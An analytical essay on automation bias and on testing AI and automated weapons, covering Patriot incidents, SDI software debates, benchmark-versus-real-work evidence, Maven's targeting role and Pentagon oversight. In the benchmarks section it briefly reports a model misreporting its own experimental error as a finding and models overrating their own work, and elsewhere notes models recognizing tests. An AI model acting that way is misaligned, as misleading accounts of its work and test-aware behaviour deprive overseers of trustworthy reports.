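Both groups supposedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, the cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, when AI was less familiar.

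The task was also very different from supervising a Patriot battery. It lasted a few minutes, and the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants some reason to stay alert. A weapon may give good advice for months before it makes a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. Crews may therefore be more vulnerable to automation bias than these experiments suggest.

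### Training and default modes

After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two losses to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. In 2017 Hawley reported that crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, especially in situations they had not practiced.

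Practicing known failures still helps, because a crew that has seen a false missile track will recognize another more easily. It helps less with failures that nobody has thought of. For example, practice with misidentified aircraft would not have taught the crew at Dhahran to restart its computer.

Changing the default mode can help even when a crew is tired or inexperienced, if everyone understands the change. Putting the launchers on standby in 2003 made things worse because it left the automatic mode on and changed the meaning of an ordinary order. Semi-automatic mode would have been simpler because nothing could fire until an operator authorized it.

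However, no default suits every target. Hawley supports automatic operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles because people could not keep up. The case for automatic operation is much weaker when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, which is why the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

Better displays and narrower criteria are further options. Crowe recommended examining ways to show on the *Vincennes*'s large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The British inquiry's complaint about Patriot's broad criteria suggests narrowing them, which would not have depended on a crew's alertness.

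### When human approval adds little

A person who approves each shot adds little protection without independent information. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but they had little information besides Patriot's own classification and the missing IFF reply. The missing reply was one of the reasons for that classification, so it gave them little independent confirmation.

In the earlier example with nine real missiles and four false alarms, an operator who cannot tell them apart and rejects one alarm in ten to be cautious would, on average, prevent 0.4 mistaken shots but let 0.9 real missiles through. An operator in contact with air-traffic controllers might reject three of the four false alarms and none of the real ones. Both would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every shot, but only the second operator would make the system safer.

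An operator's approval also adds little if there is no time to check the system, or if training and orders discourage hesitation. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined it and in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

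*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI in weapons by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. That is true of much of the hardware, but too strong as a general rule. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War, and it could have given the battery in Kuwait working communications and the missing IFF codes. Still, a crew cannot make such changes during an engagement, so someone has to make them beforehand.

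After the F/A-18 was lost, Patriot units could no longer fire, even in self-defense, without specific permission from Air Force controllers outside the battery. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the effects of the delay remained unknown.

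## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

The history of overpromised weapons is a good reason to distrust claims about AI that nobody has tested in realistic use. But it gives little reason to expect AI to disappoint, because the weapons did less than their makers promised, while AI has often done more than forecasters expected. The methods for testing weapons carry over only partly, because an AI model can do many jobs, its developer changes it often, and its copies tend to make the same mistakes.

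### Four premises

The argument for treating AI like an oversold weapon assumes that buyers cannot inspect the product, sellers gain from optimism, tests are easier than real use, and failures have serious consequences. If all four assumptions hold, institutions will tend to rely on AI too much and discover the mistake late.

Buyers can inspect AI only in part. Nobody, including the developer, can read the billions of numbers inside a large model and work out what it will do in every case, but a buyer can often try the model on real work within hours. The Army, by contrast, had no way to try Patriot against an Iraqi Scud before the Gulf War.

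AI companies gain from optimism. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI introduces its model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. Officials can be just as enthusiastic. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin quotes an Army general who compared the effect of AI to the nuclear arms race and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. Lin reads such statements as signs of what officials consider important, not as assessments of what AI has done. Still, AI customers can punish a company for exaggerating faster than the Pentagon could. A firm that rents a model by the month can stop paying as soon as the model disappoints, whereas the Army canceled the Sergeant York three years after exercising the first production option.

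The harm from a failure depends on how the AI is used. An editor can fix a bad chart in a few minutes, while striking the wrong target can kill people. The comparison with weapons is therefore strongest for AI inside a weapon and weakest for office work that somebody checks.

AI systems, like weapons, often face easier conditions in tests than in use. In 2021 General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, imagined a gunner who had to identify vehicles on flash cards with 90 percent accuracy to qualify. He expected a trained algorithm to do better. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that flash cards leave out much of what makes the gunner's job hard, including dirt on the lens, a noisy video feed and an enemy trying to hide. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a flash card test still doesn't measure performance under those conditions.

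### Parnas and the Eastport group

David Parnas raised a more basic problem with testing in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system. He did not object to weapons research in general, and he had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

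His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. A steel beam that holds ten tons and twelve tons will also hold eleven, because a small change in load causes a small change in strain. Engineers can therefore test a few loads and infer the rest. They cannot do this with software, because a program may work with one input and fail with an almost identical one, and it has far too many possible states to test them all.

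Programmers make software reliable by watching it fail in use and repairing it. Parnas recalled that programmers traveled by helicopter to Navy ships to make changes, and that debugging notes were still on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

The first realistic test of a missile defense would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could repair the program. The enemy could use warheads and decoys that the designers had never seen, and could destroy part of the network connecting the sensors and weapons. Parnas had seen software cope with broken components only where the breakdowns were rare and independent, but an attack would cause many at once.

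The rest of the panel reached a different conclusion that December. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), its report to the program's director, found that engineers could develop the technology for the software within several years, but only if the whole defense was designed to be testable.

The group admitted that nobody could test a missile defense at full scale without a war. The same was true of a nuclear attack, but the United States still had confidence in its nuclear missiles, partly because missiles generally fail independently. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect roughly the same proportion to hit in an attack. The country also had several kinds of nuclear weapon, so a Soviet defense against one would not stop the others.

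The group wanted to build the missile defense on the same principles. Small groups of satellites would fight largely on their own, and testers could infer how the whole system would perform from tests of its parts. Tight coordination, for example to avoid shooting twice at one target, improved performance by only about 20 percent and was likely to cause trouble. The group also criticized contractors who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later.

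Bowyer (2002) describes a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between Parnas and two members of the panel. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would cause the proposed missile defense to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this finding. Nobody built the system, so the prediction was never tested.

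The Eastport group's answer has a weakness, though. Missiles may fail independently of one another, but every group of satellites would probably have run much the same software, so a decoy that fooled one group could have fooled the others too.

### Which of Parnas's points apply to learned systems?

Parnas also dismissed much of the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote rules of thumb and added another whenever the program met a case it could not handle. Developers train today's AI models on examples instead of writing the rules, so his criticism of handwritten rules mostly does not apply to them, but some of his other points do.

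A small change in the input, such as a slight alteration to an image, can still cause a large error. The arithmetic inside a model is mostly smooth, but the final answer jumps from one label to another.

Mathematical proof is only a partial remedy. Engineers can now prove properties of much larger programs than the examples Parnas knew, which had fewer than 500 lines. But as he pointed out, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Nobody can specify exactly what every missile launcher looks like from every angle, which is why engineers train programs on examples instead.

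His main objection, the lack of realistic use, does not apply to most AI. People use AI models for real work every day, and developers can learn from the failures and release better versions. The objection still applies to AI meant for a large war, because peacetime use cannot reproduce an enemy trying hard to defeat the system.

### What AI does to the arithmetic of trials

For AI, as for weapons, 29 straight successes support a claim of 90 percent reliability only if the trials are independent and realistic and the design stays the same. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with AI.

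A missile has one main job that testers can reproduce, but a general AI model does not. Twenty-nine successes at summarizing contracts are weak evidence that a model can write software. To support a claim of 90 percent reliability in each of 20 kinds of task, testers would need 29 successes in each, or 580 in total.

The ranking of models also changes with the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. Even a perfect score in one field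 would support a claim of only about 85 percent reliability there. That may be enough to compare models, but not to show that one can work unsupervised.

Updating an AI model, like repairing a missile, raises doubt about whether earlier trials still count. If a model succeeds in 20 trials before an update and nine after it, those nine alone support a claim of only about 72 percent reliability. Outsiders often cannot tell how much the developer changed, so they cannot judge how far the first 20 still count.

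Copies of an AI model also share its errors. Suppose 1,000 missiles each have an 80 percent chance of hitting their targets, and their failures are independent. About 800 will hit, almost certainly between 760 and 840. Now suppose 1,000 drones run the same recognition program, which works in clear air but fails in haze, and one day in five is hazy. The average success rate is still 80 percent, but on a hazy day every drone fails. Testing 1,000 copies on a clear day is little better than testing one. Using several different models would provide some of the diversity that the Eastport group valued, unless their developers had trained them on data with the same gaps.

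A good confidence score would make errors easier to manage, because people could check only the doubtful answers. But after the change of viewing angle, the Air Force's target-recognition program was right about 25 percent of the time and still reported 90 percent confidence. Lin instead describes the 90 percent as the program's confidence in its wrong answers. Either way, a unit that reviewed only low-scoring answers would probably have missed most of the roughly 75 errors in every 100 images.

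Yet anyone who tried the new angle would have found this fault quickly, because a program that is right 25 percent of the time has a 99.9 percent chance of making at least one error in five images. It is harder to know which conditions to try and to get the images. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the military may have a lot of overhead imagery from satellites and drones but very little of other kinds. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps in the training data with artificial images. The shortage affects testing too, since a view missing from the training data is likely to be missing from the test data.

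Random trials are even less informative when there is an enemy. If one input in 1,000 fools a program, random testing will show that it is 99.9 percent reliable, but an enemy who discovers that input can use it every time. Lin describes a military system trained to detect people by the way they move. A squad of marines evaded it by hiding under cardboard boxes, walking behind a small tree and turning somersaults for more than 1,000 feet.

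Combining several sensors might make such tricks harder, because the enemy would have to fool them all. But Jatho and Kroll pointed out that each new sensor also gives the enemy another input to manipulate, and they considered it an open question whether the extra sensors help.

Some models also show signs of recognizing a test, so their behavior in tests may not represent their behavior in use.

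### Machines that act and software that coordinates

Lin distinguishes artifactual technologies, which provide a physical capability, from architectural technologies, which organize things that already exist. Rail guns and lasers are artifactual. The shipping container is architectural because, although it is only a steel box, it changed how ships, cranes and trucks worked together. Most military systems combine both, so Lin treats the two categories as ends of a scale.

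Founders of new defense companies present AI as the leading architectural technology. They argue that software is cheap to change and less constrained by physics than a rail gun. They cite Ukraine, where cheap reconnaissance drones have helped artillery find its targets. Critics reply that the Ukrainians also depended on Western intelligence, steady supplies and skilled operators. Lin doubts that companies can keep updating software within weeks once they face military certification, secrecy rules and operational tests.

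The distinction helps explain why AI can improve faster than a rail gun, but also why the most ambitious military uses of AI are hard to test. The Eastport group warned that tests of separate parts reveal little about a system that relies heavily on coordination. If an AI system's job is to coordinate a whole force, good results from each drone and sensor are weak evidence that the force will work.

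The military successes Lin lists are narrower. One AI system helps infrared satellites detect missiles, and another identifies radars that threaten a fighter aircraft. GAMECHANGER searches the Pentagon's policy documents, and PANDA predicts which parts will fail on more than 3,000 aircraft. People can check some of these results, such as by inspecting a part before replacing it. But part of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Lin's source for the satellite system is its contractor's announcement, and the source for PANDA is a post on Amazon's cloud-computing blog.

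The Air Force has deliberately kept some uses of AI narrow. An official named Cropsey told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that operators can second-guess a system if they still have a good idea of what its results should look like.

When AI works quickly, such checks can become the slowest part of the job. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes an exercise in which people wrote three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes. AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI plans would have worked. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, nearly as long per plan as people took to write theirs.

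### Where AI is easier to test and repair

Trials of AI are usually much cheaper than trials of missiles. Supporting a claim of 99.9 percent reliability takes about 3,000 successes without a failure, and few armed forces could afford to fire that many missiles. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. At that speed, 3,000 tasks would take 2,000 hours, or 20 hours for 100 copies working at once. Buyers can also keep a set of test tasks and rerun it after every update, which partly solves the problem of changing versions.

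Judging results can take longer than producing them. A computer can mark answers to many mathematics problems, but an experienced person has to decide whether a research plan is good. Cheap trials therefore help most where people can agree in advance on what counts as a right answer.

Repairs to AI can also be fast. A developer can replace every copy of a model on its own servers with one update, whereas the Pentagon once expected to spend $1.69 billion fixing early F-35s. But a learned system usually has no single faulty line of code to correct. The developer may have to train it on new examples, which can change how it behaves in other situations.

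The records of progress also differ greatly. The Sparrow missile took more than 20 years to come close to its test success rate in combat. AI models have improved faster than past trends suggested. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, which was higher than the trend among reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A buyer who assumed that AI would fall short because weapons did would have been wrong about much of the last few years.

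### Benchmarks and work

Much of the evidence of fast progress comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A high score shows real ability, but the same model can still do poorly at work that looks easier.

OpenAI reports nearly perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested the same model on some of Epoch's ordinary work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score for GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, which counts how many of a model's results on paid freelance projects are at least as good as a professional's.

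| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Performance on unfamiliar puzzles | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems solved | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Performance at tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Epoch's own work | Share of the employer's quality criteria met | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as a professional's | about 21% |

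The scores measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. At Epoch, work that meets 65 percent of the criteria still fails. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

Benchmarks can mislead for several reasons. Designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to match what people can do. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself. Work also requires judgment about what matters. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models, although its own mistake had caused it.

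Epoch reported on six models in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), and none met the standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also ranked their own work above better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model grade its own work.

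The pass rate of zero comes from one employer, Epoch, which has high standards and used a small set of tasks. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step, so the pass rate leaves out the most obvious success.

### How trust and distrust go stale

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly evidence about AI can go out of date. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects, and the best AI agent matched a professional on 2.5 percent of them, or six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. A firm that sensibly decided against AI after testing it in 2025 and never tested it again would now be missing a good deal of useful help. It would still get substandard work more than half the time if it handed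 over every project.

Trust can become misplaced even when a model improves, because people may stop checking its work. Suppose 10 percent of a model's outputs contain errors and its users catch nine in ten of them, so 1 percent of outputs still have an error after checking. A new version makes errors in only 2 percent of outputs, but its users relax and catch one in five, so 1.6 percent still have an error after checking. A test of the model alone would show only the improvement. Jatho and Kroll recommended testing people and machines together as one system.

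Testers have to work quickly to keep up with new AI models. Epoch published its results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in late October 2026, and about three weeks later it published results for their successors. The Navy's estimate of Sparrow's reliability could stay useful for years because the missile changed slowly, but an estimate for an AI model may describe a version that people have already stopped using.

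### Readiness levels for machine learning

Readiness levels have to account for the same rate of change. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) adapts the scale for engineers who build a machine learning system for a particular purpose. Its ten levels run from 0 for early research to 9 for a system in use. Reviewers approve each step, and the team keeps a written record of the system's data, intended use and known limits. A project can move back down the scale when someone finds a fault.

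Allowing the number to move back down is a sensible addition, because a learned system can become less reliable when conditions no longer resemble its training data. The written record would help a buyer more than the number. If the Air Force program's record had listed only images taken from an oblique angle, a reader could have seen that nobody had tested the system on overhead images.

The method suits a general model less well. A buyer who rents a model usually cannot see its training data or control its updates. A model may also be ready for one job but not another. Claude Fable 5.1 could make Epoch's basic charts, but it produced a cluttered graphic when Epoch asked it to design one in the house style. A single readiness level for the model would be wrong about at least one of those tasks.

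Newer tests such as Epoch's score the task instead. In the scheme Hong and colleagues use, a score of 100 percent means Epoch would be willing to automate that task. This score is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but producing it takes a lot of expert time, and another employer with different standards would have to repeat the test. The method also works best for jobs an office does every week. A navy cannot build the same kind of record for a fleet battle, so the older scale's questions about prototypes and realistic conditions are still useful there.

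## On what evidence do governments and firms rely on AI now?

Most of the public evidence behind today's reliance on AI shows how many people use it and how fast it works. There is much less evidence of how often it is right at a particular job, especially in military targeting, where mistakes do the most harm. Some firms measure how well AI does the work they give it, and one developer has publicly limited how far it relies on its own safety tools.

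### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In his strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is to treat a supplier's ability to meet that schedule as a primary criterion when buying models.

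Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive the laws on operational and live-fire tests, but Congress wrote those mainly for major weapons. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports may fall outside those laws, in which case the board could waive most of the rules that govern its testing.

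The strategy requires the CDAO to measure how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission effect. Mission effect would be an excellent measure if someone compared results with and without the AI. Use is easier to count, but heavy use doesn't show that people are right to rely on a system. Hegseth also ordered a budget review of any exercise that does not meaningfully include AI, which gives commanders a reason to use it even if it doesn't help. The strategy's public text sets no minimum accuracy for any military task.

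The Pentagon announced in June that its use of AI had risen by 1,775 percent. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) noted that fewer than half of the Pentagon's employees used AI and that the quality of the work remained unproven.

Hegseth's main argument for speed is that military AI is a race. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment," and that the department would treat barriers, including test and evaluation, as operational risks. This argument has considerable merit, because if approval takes two years, soldiers will be using a model far worse than the one on their own phones.

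A month allows thousands of automated trials but is probably too short to find out how a tired staff uses a new model in a realistic exercise. The strategy does not specify which uses can wait for such an exercise.

### The June memorandum

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay." The assurance pillar requires them to test AI systems and ensure that they are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

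The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend. By these definitions, the Air Force's target-recognition program was arguably reliable but not robust, because it performed well from one viewing angle and badly from another.

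The memorandum gave the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI, with the defense secretary acting through the director of the National Security Agency. White House officials review the methods before publication, and the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate," so outsiders may never see some of them. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

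Another clause forbids arrangements that let a company make material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to an AI system that troops depend on. It is mainly about who controls the technology, but it also protects test results, which an unannounced update could make obsolete.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon was right to remove barriers, and should have done so sooner, but lacks the staff, policies and test facilities needed to use AI widely. The seven priority projects in the Pentagon's strategy were due to hold their first demonstrations by July. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed the deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. In May, it had increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity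 to evaluate them.

Some of their evidence is weaker. They write that NSPM-11 requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but its public text has no such rule. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy. They also complain that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance. It does assign the job of writing test methods, but not the job of testing each system before people use it, so their main criticism still holds. They support their claim that models are unreliable with HalluLens, a test of how often models invent facts, but its results date from 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

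Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, but they also predict that operators will bypass a model if nobody has mapped its failure modes. So far, operators have used the Pentagon's best-known AI system rather than bypassing it.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video automatically. Its best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the target and compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order an attack and watch the result. Language models summarize reports, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

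*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. Between those dates, the United States relied on it heavily in its air war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

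| Public figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Speed |
| About 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Scale |
| Up to 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text) processed in a day | Use |
| About 20 people matching a targeting staff of over 2,000 in exercises | Labor saved |

CSIS says the number of targets on the first day was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both comparisons count targets but don't measure how many were correct.

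Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what Maven had produced during the campaign. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but he gave no error rate. Officials have not said how many targets the software proposed, how many of those targets people rejected, or how many strikes hit something other than what the crew expected.

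It is unclear which language model did what. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank the first day's targets. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok, another company's model, with a direct role.

The best-known public accuracy figures for Maven are two years older than the war. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those figures measured the task itself in more than one kind of weather, but image recognition has improved since then, so they cannot show how Maven performed over Iran.

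On the first day of the war, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. Breaking Defense says the cause was reportedly outdated intelligence, and notes that armies made such mistakes before they had AI. It is not publicly known whether Maven contributed. If the report is right, better image recognition might not have helped, because the building could have matched its description in the files. Testing the recognition software alone would also have missed the problem.

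The White House insisted that every target in the campaign against Iran was a legitimate military one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that news organizations reported visible destruction of civilian facilities and that critics blamed overreliance on AI. Neither side has published the figures that would settle the question. The damage shows that at least some strikes went wrong, or that commanders accepted harm to civilian buildings, but not that software chose the targets.

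The Pentagon could estimate the error rate from a fairly small sample. If investigators examined 299 randomly chosen targets out of the 13,000 and found every one correctly identified, they could say with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of all the targets were correctly identified. That would still allow for as many as 130 mistakes, but it would be far better evidence than a count of tokens. The hard part would be establishing what had been at each site before the strike.

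### Faster work and less time to check

Maven's supporters make a strong argument that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Without software, most of those images would go unexamined.

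It matters how commanders use the time they save. If 2,000 people each work 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they have 24 hours of labor for each target. If 20 people do the same work in the same time, they have about 14 minutes for each, including any checking. The software may do most of the other work, but 14 minutes is not long to discover that a military building has become a school. A commander could instead keep 200 people and give them nearly two and a half hours per target.

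Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also reports former officials' view that the software largely did what its programmers intended, but its users may have been unable to keep up. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. This is a criticism of strategy, because no targeting system could have determined whether more strikes would make Iran give in.

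Relying on one system may also make it harder for analysts to notice when two sources disagree. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Analysts no longer have to copy data from one screen to another, which should prevent some errors, but copying may also have given them a chance to compare the sources.

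The model inside Maven is changing as well. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which requires military suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. When another model replaces Claude, the Pentagon will have to recheck whatever it has learned about Maven's performance.

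In March 2026, during the war, the deputy defense secretary made the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal year 2027. The public evidence for the decision is mostly the figures in the table, though the decision may well be right.

### Ten projects and the Pentagon's own guidelines

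In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets of "Responsible AI," its term for making AI safe and trustworthy. The tenets cover areas such as governance, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how well the Pentagon follows them. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included AI agents and software that recognizes targets.

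| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Took steps to set up an oversight body | 9 |
| Took steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Will monitor the system's output continuously | 7 |
| Do not know whether anyone will monitor it continuously | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| No requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The most worrying result is that three offices did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously. Without monitoring, an office may not learn that its system's performance has changed until there is an accident. Identifying risks, however, may be a good sign, because the six offices that found some may have looked harder than the other four.

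EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) points out that GAO conducted the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, and that ten projects cannot represent the 378 or more that the department had reported by February 2026. Some of the ten were also at an early stage. The survey covered rules and oversight, so it does not show how accurately any of the systems works.

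The Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for helping these projects, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts in February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council where the components discuss their problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter. Officials from four components told GAO that they had difficulties during those months that a meeting could have helped with. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

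A full staff would not remove every obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that the Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force complained of suppliers who disclosed too little about their models' data and design. An office that cannot inspect a model has more reason to test it on the office's own tasks.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage but had done neither by October 22, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction.

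Britain's rules for military AI are binding, unlike the American tenets, which are guidance. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a directive that the armed forces and defense agencies must follow. It covers AI systems from planning through testing to use, and it requires organizations to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

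A binding rule still does not show that anyone has measured a system's performance, and a British office under pressure to move fast could fill in the forms badly. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British institute RUSI, warns that as AI tools become routine throughout a military, people may give up careful consideration for speed. The problem extends beyond the United States, since NATO allies also use the Maven Smart System.

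### Thirteen purchases

Civilian agencies also buy AI, usually for less dangerous work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases: four each by the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and two by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies.

The choice of contract can prevent an agency from requiring tests. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities draft plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one, which did not let them require the supplier to keep testing the product after the award. FEMA got the software sooner but gave up a way of finding out whether its planning features worked well enough.

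Agencies sometimes get AI they didn't ask for. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a customer service chatbot. An agency that never specified what a chatbot should do has no standard to test it against. This may not matter much for maintenance requests, but the Department of Veterans Affairs also got AI it hadn't asked for when it bought medical software.

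Agencies also lack people who can judge the AI they are buying. Officials working on veterans' benefits told GAO they struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts. The government's buying guidance encourages agencies to test AI before they sign a contract but does not require it.

The officials' complaints about slow buying are fair. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and by then the technology is no longer new. An official at the General Services Administration compared today's AI market to the early days of search engines and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. Short contracts would reduce that risk, especially if agencies told each other which products had worked.

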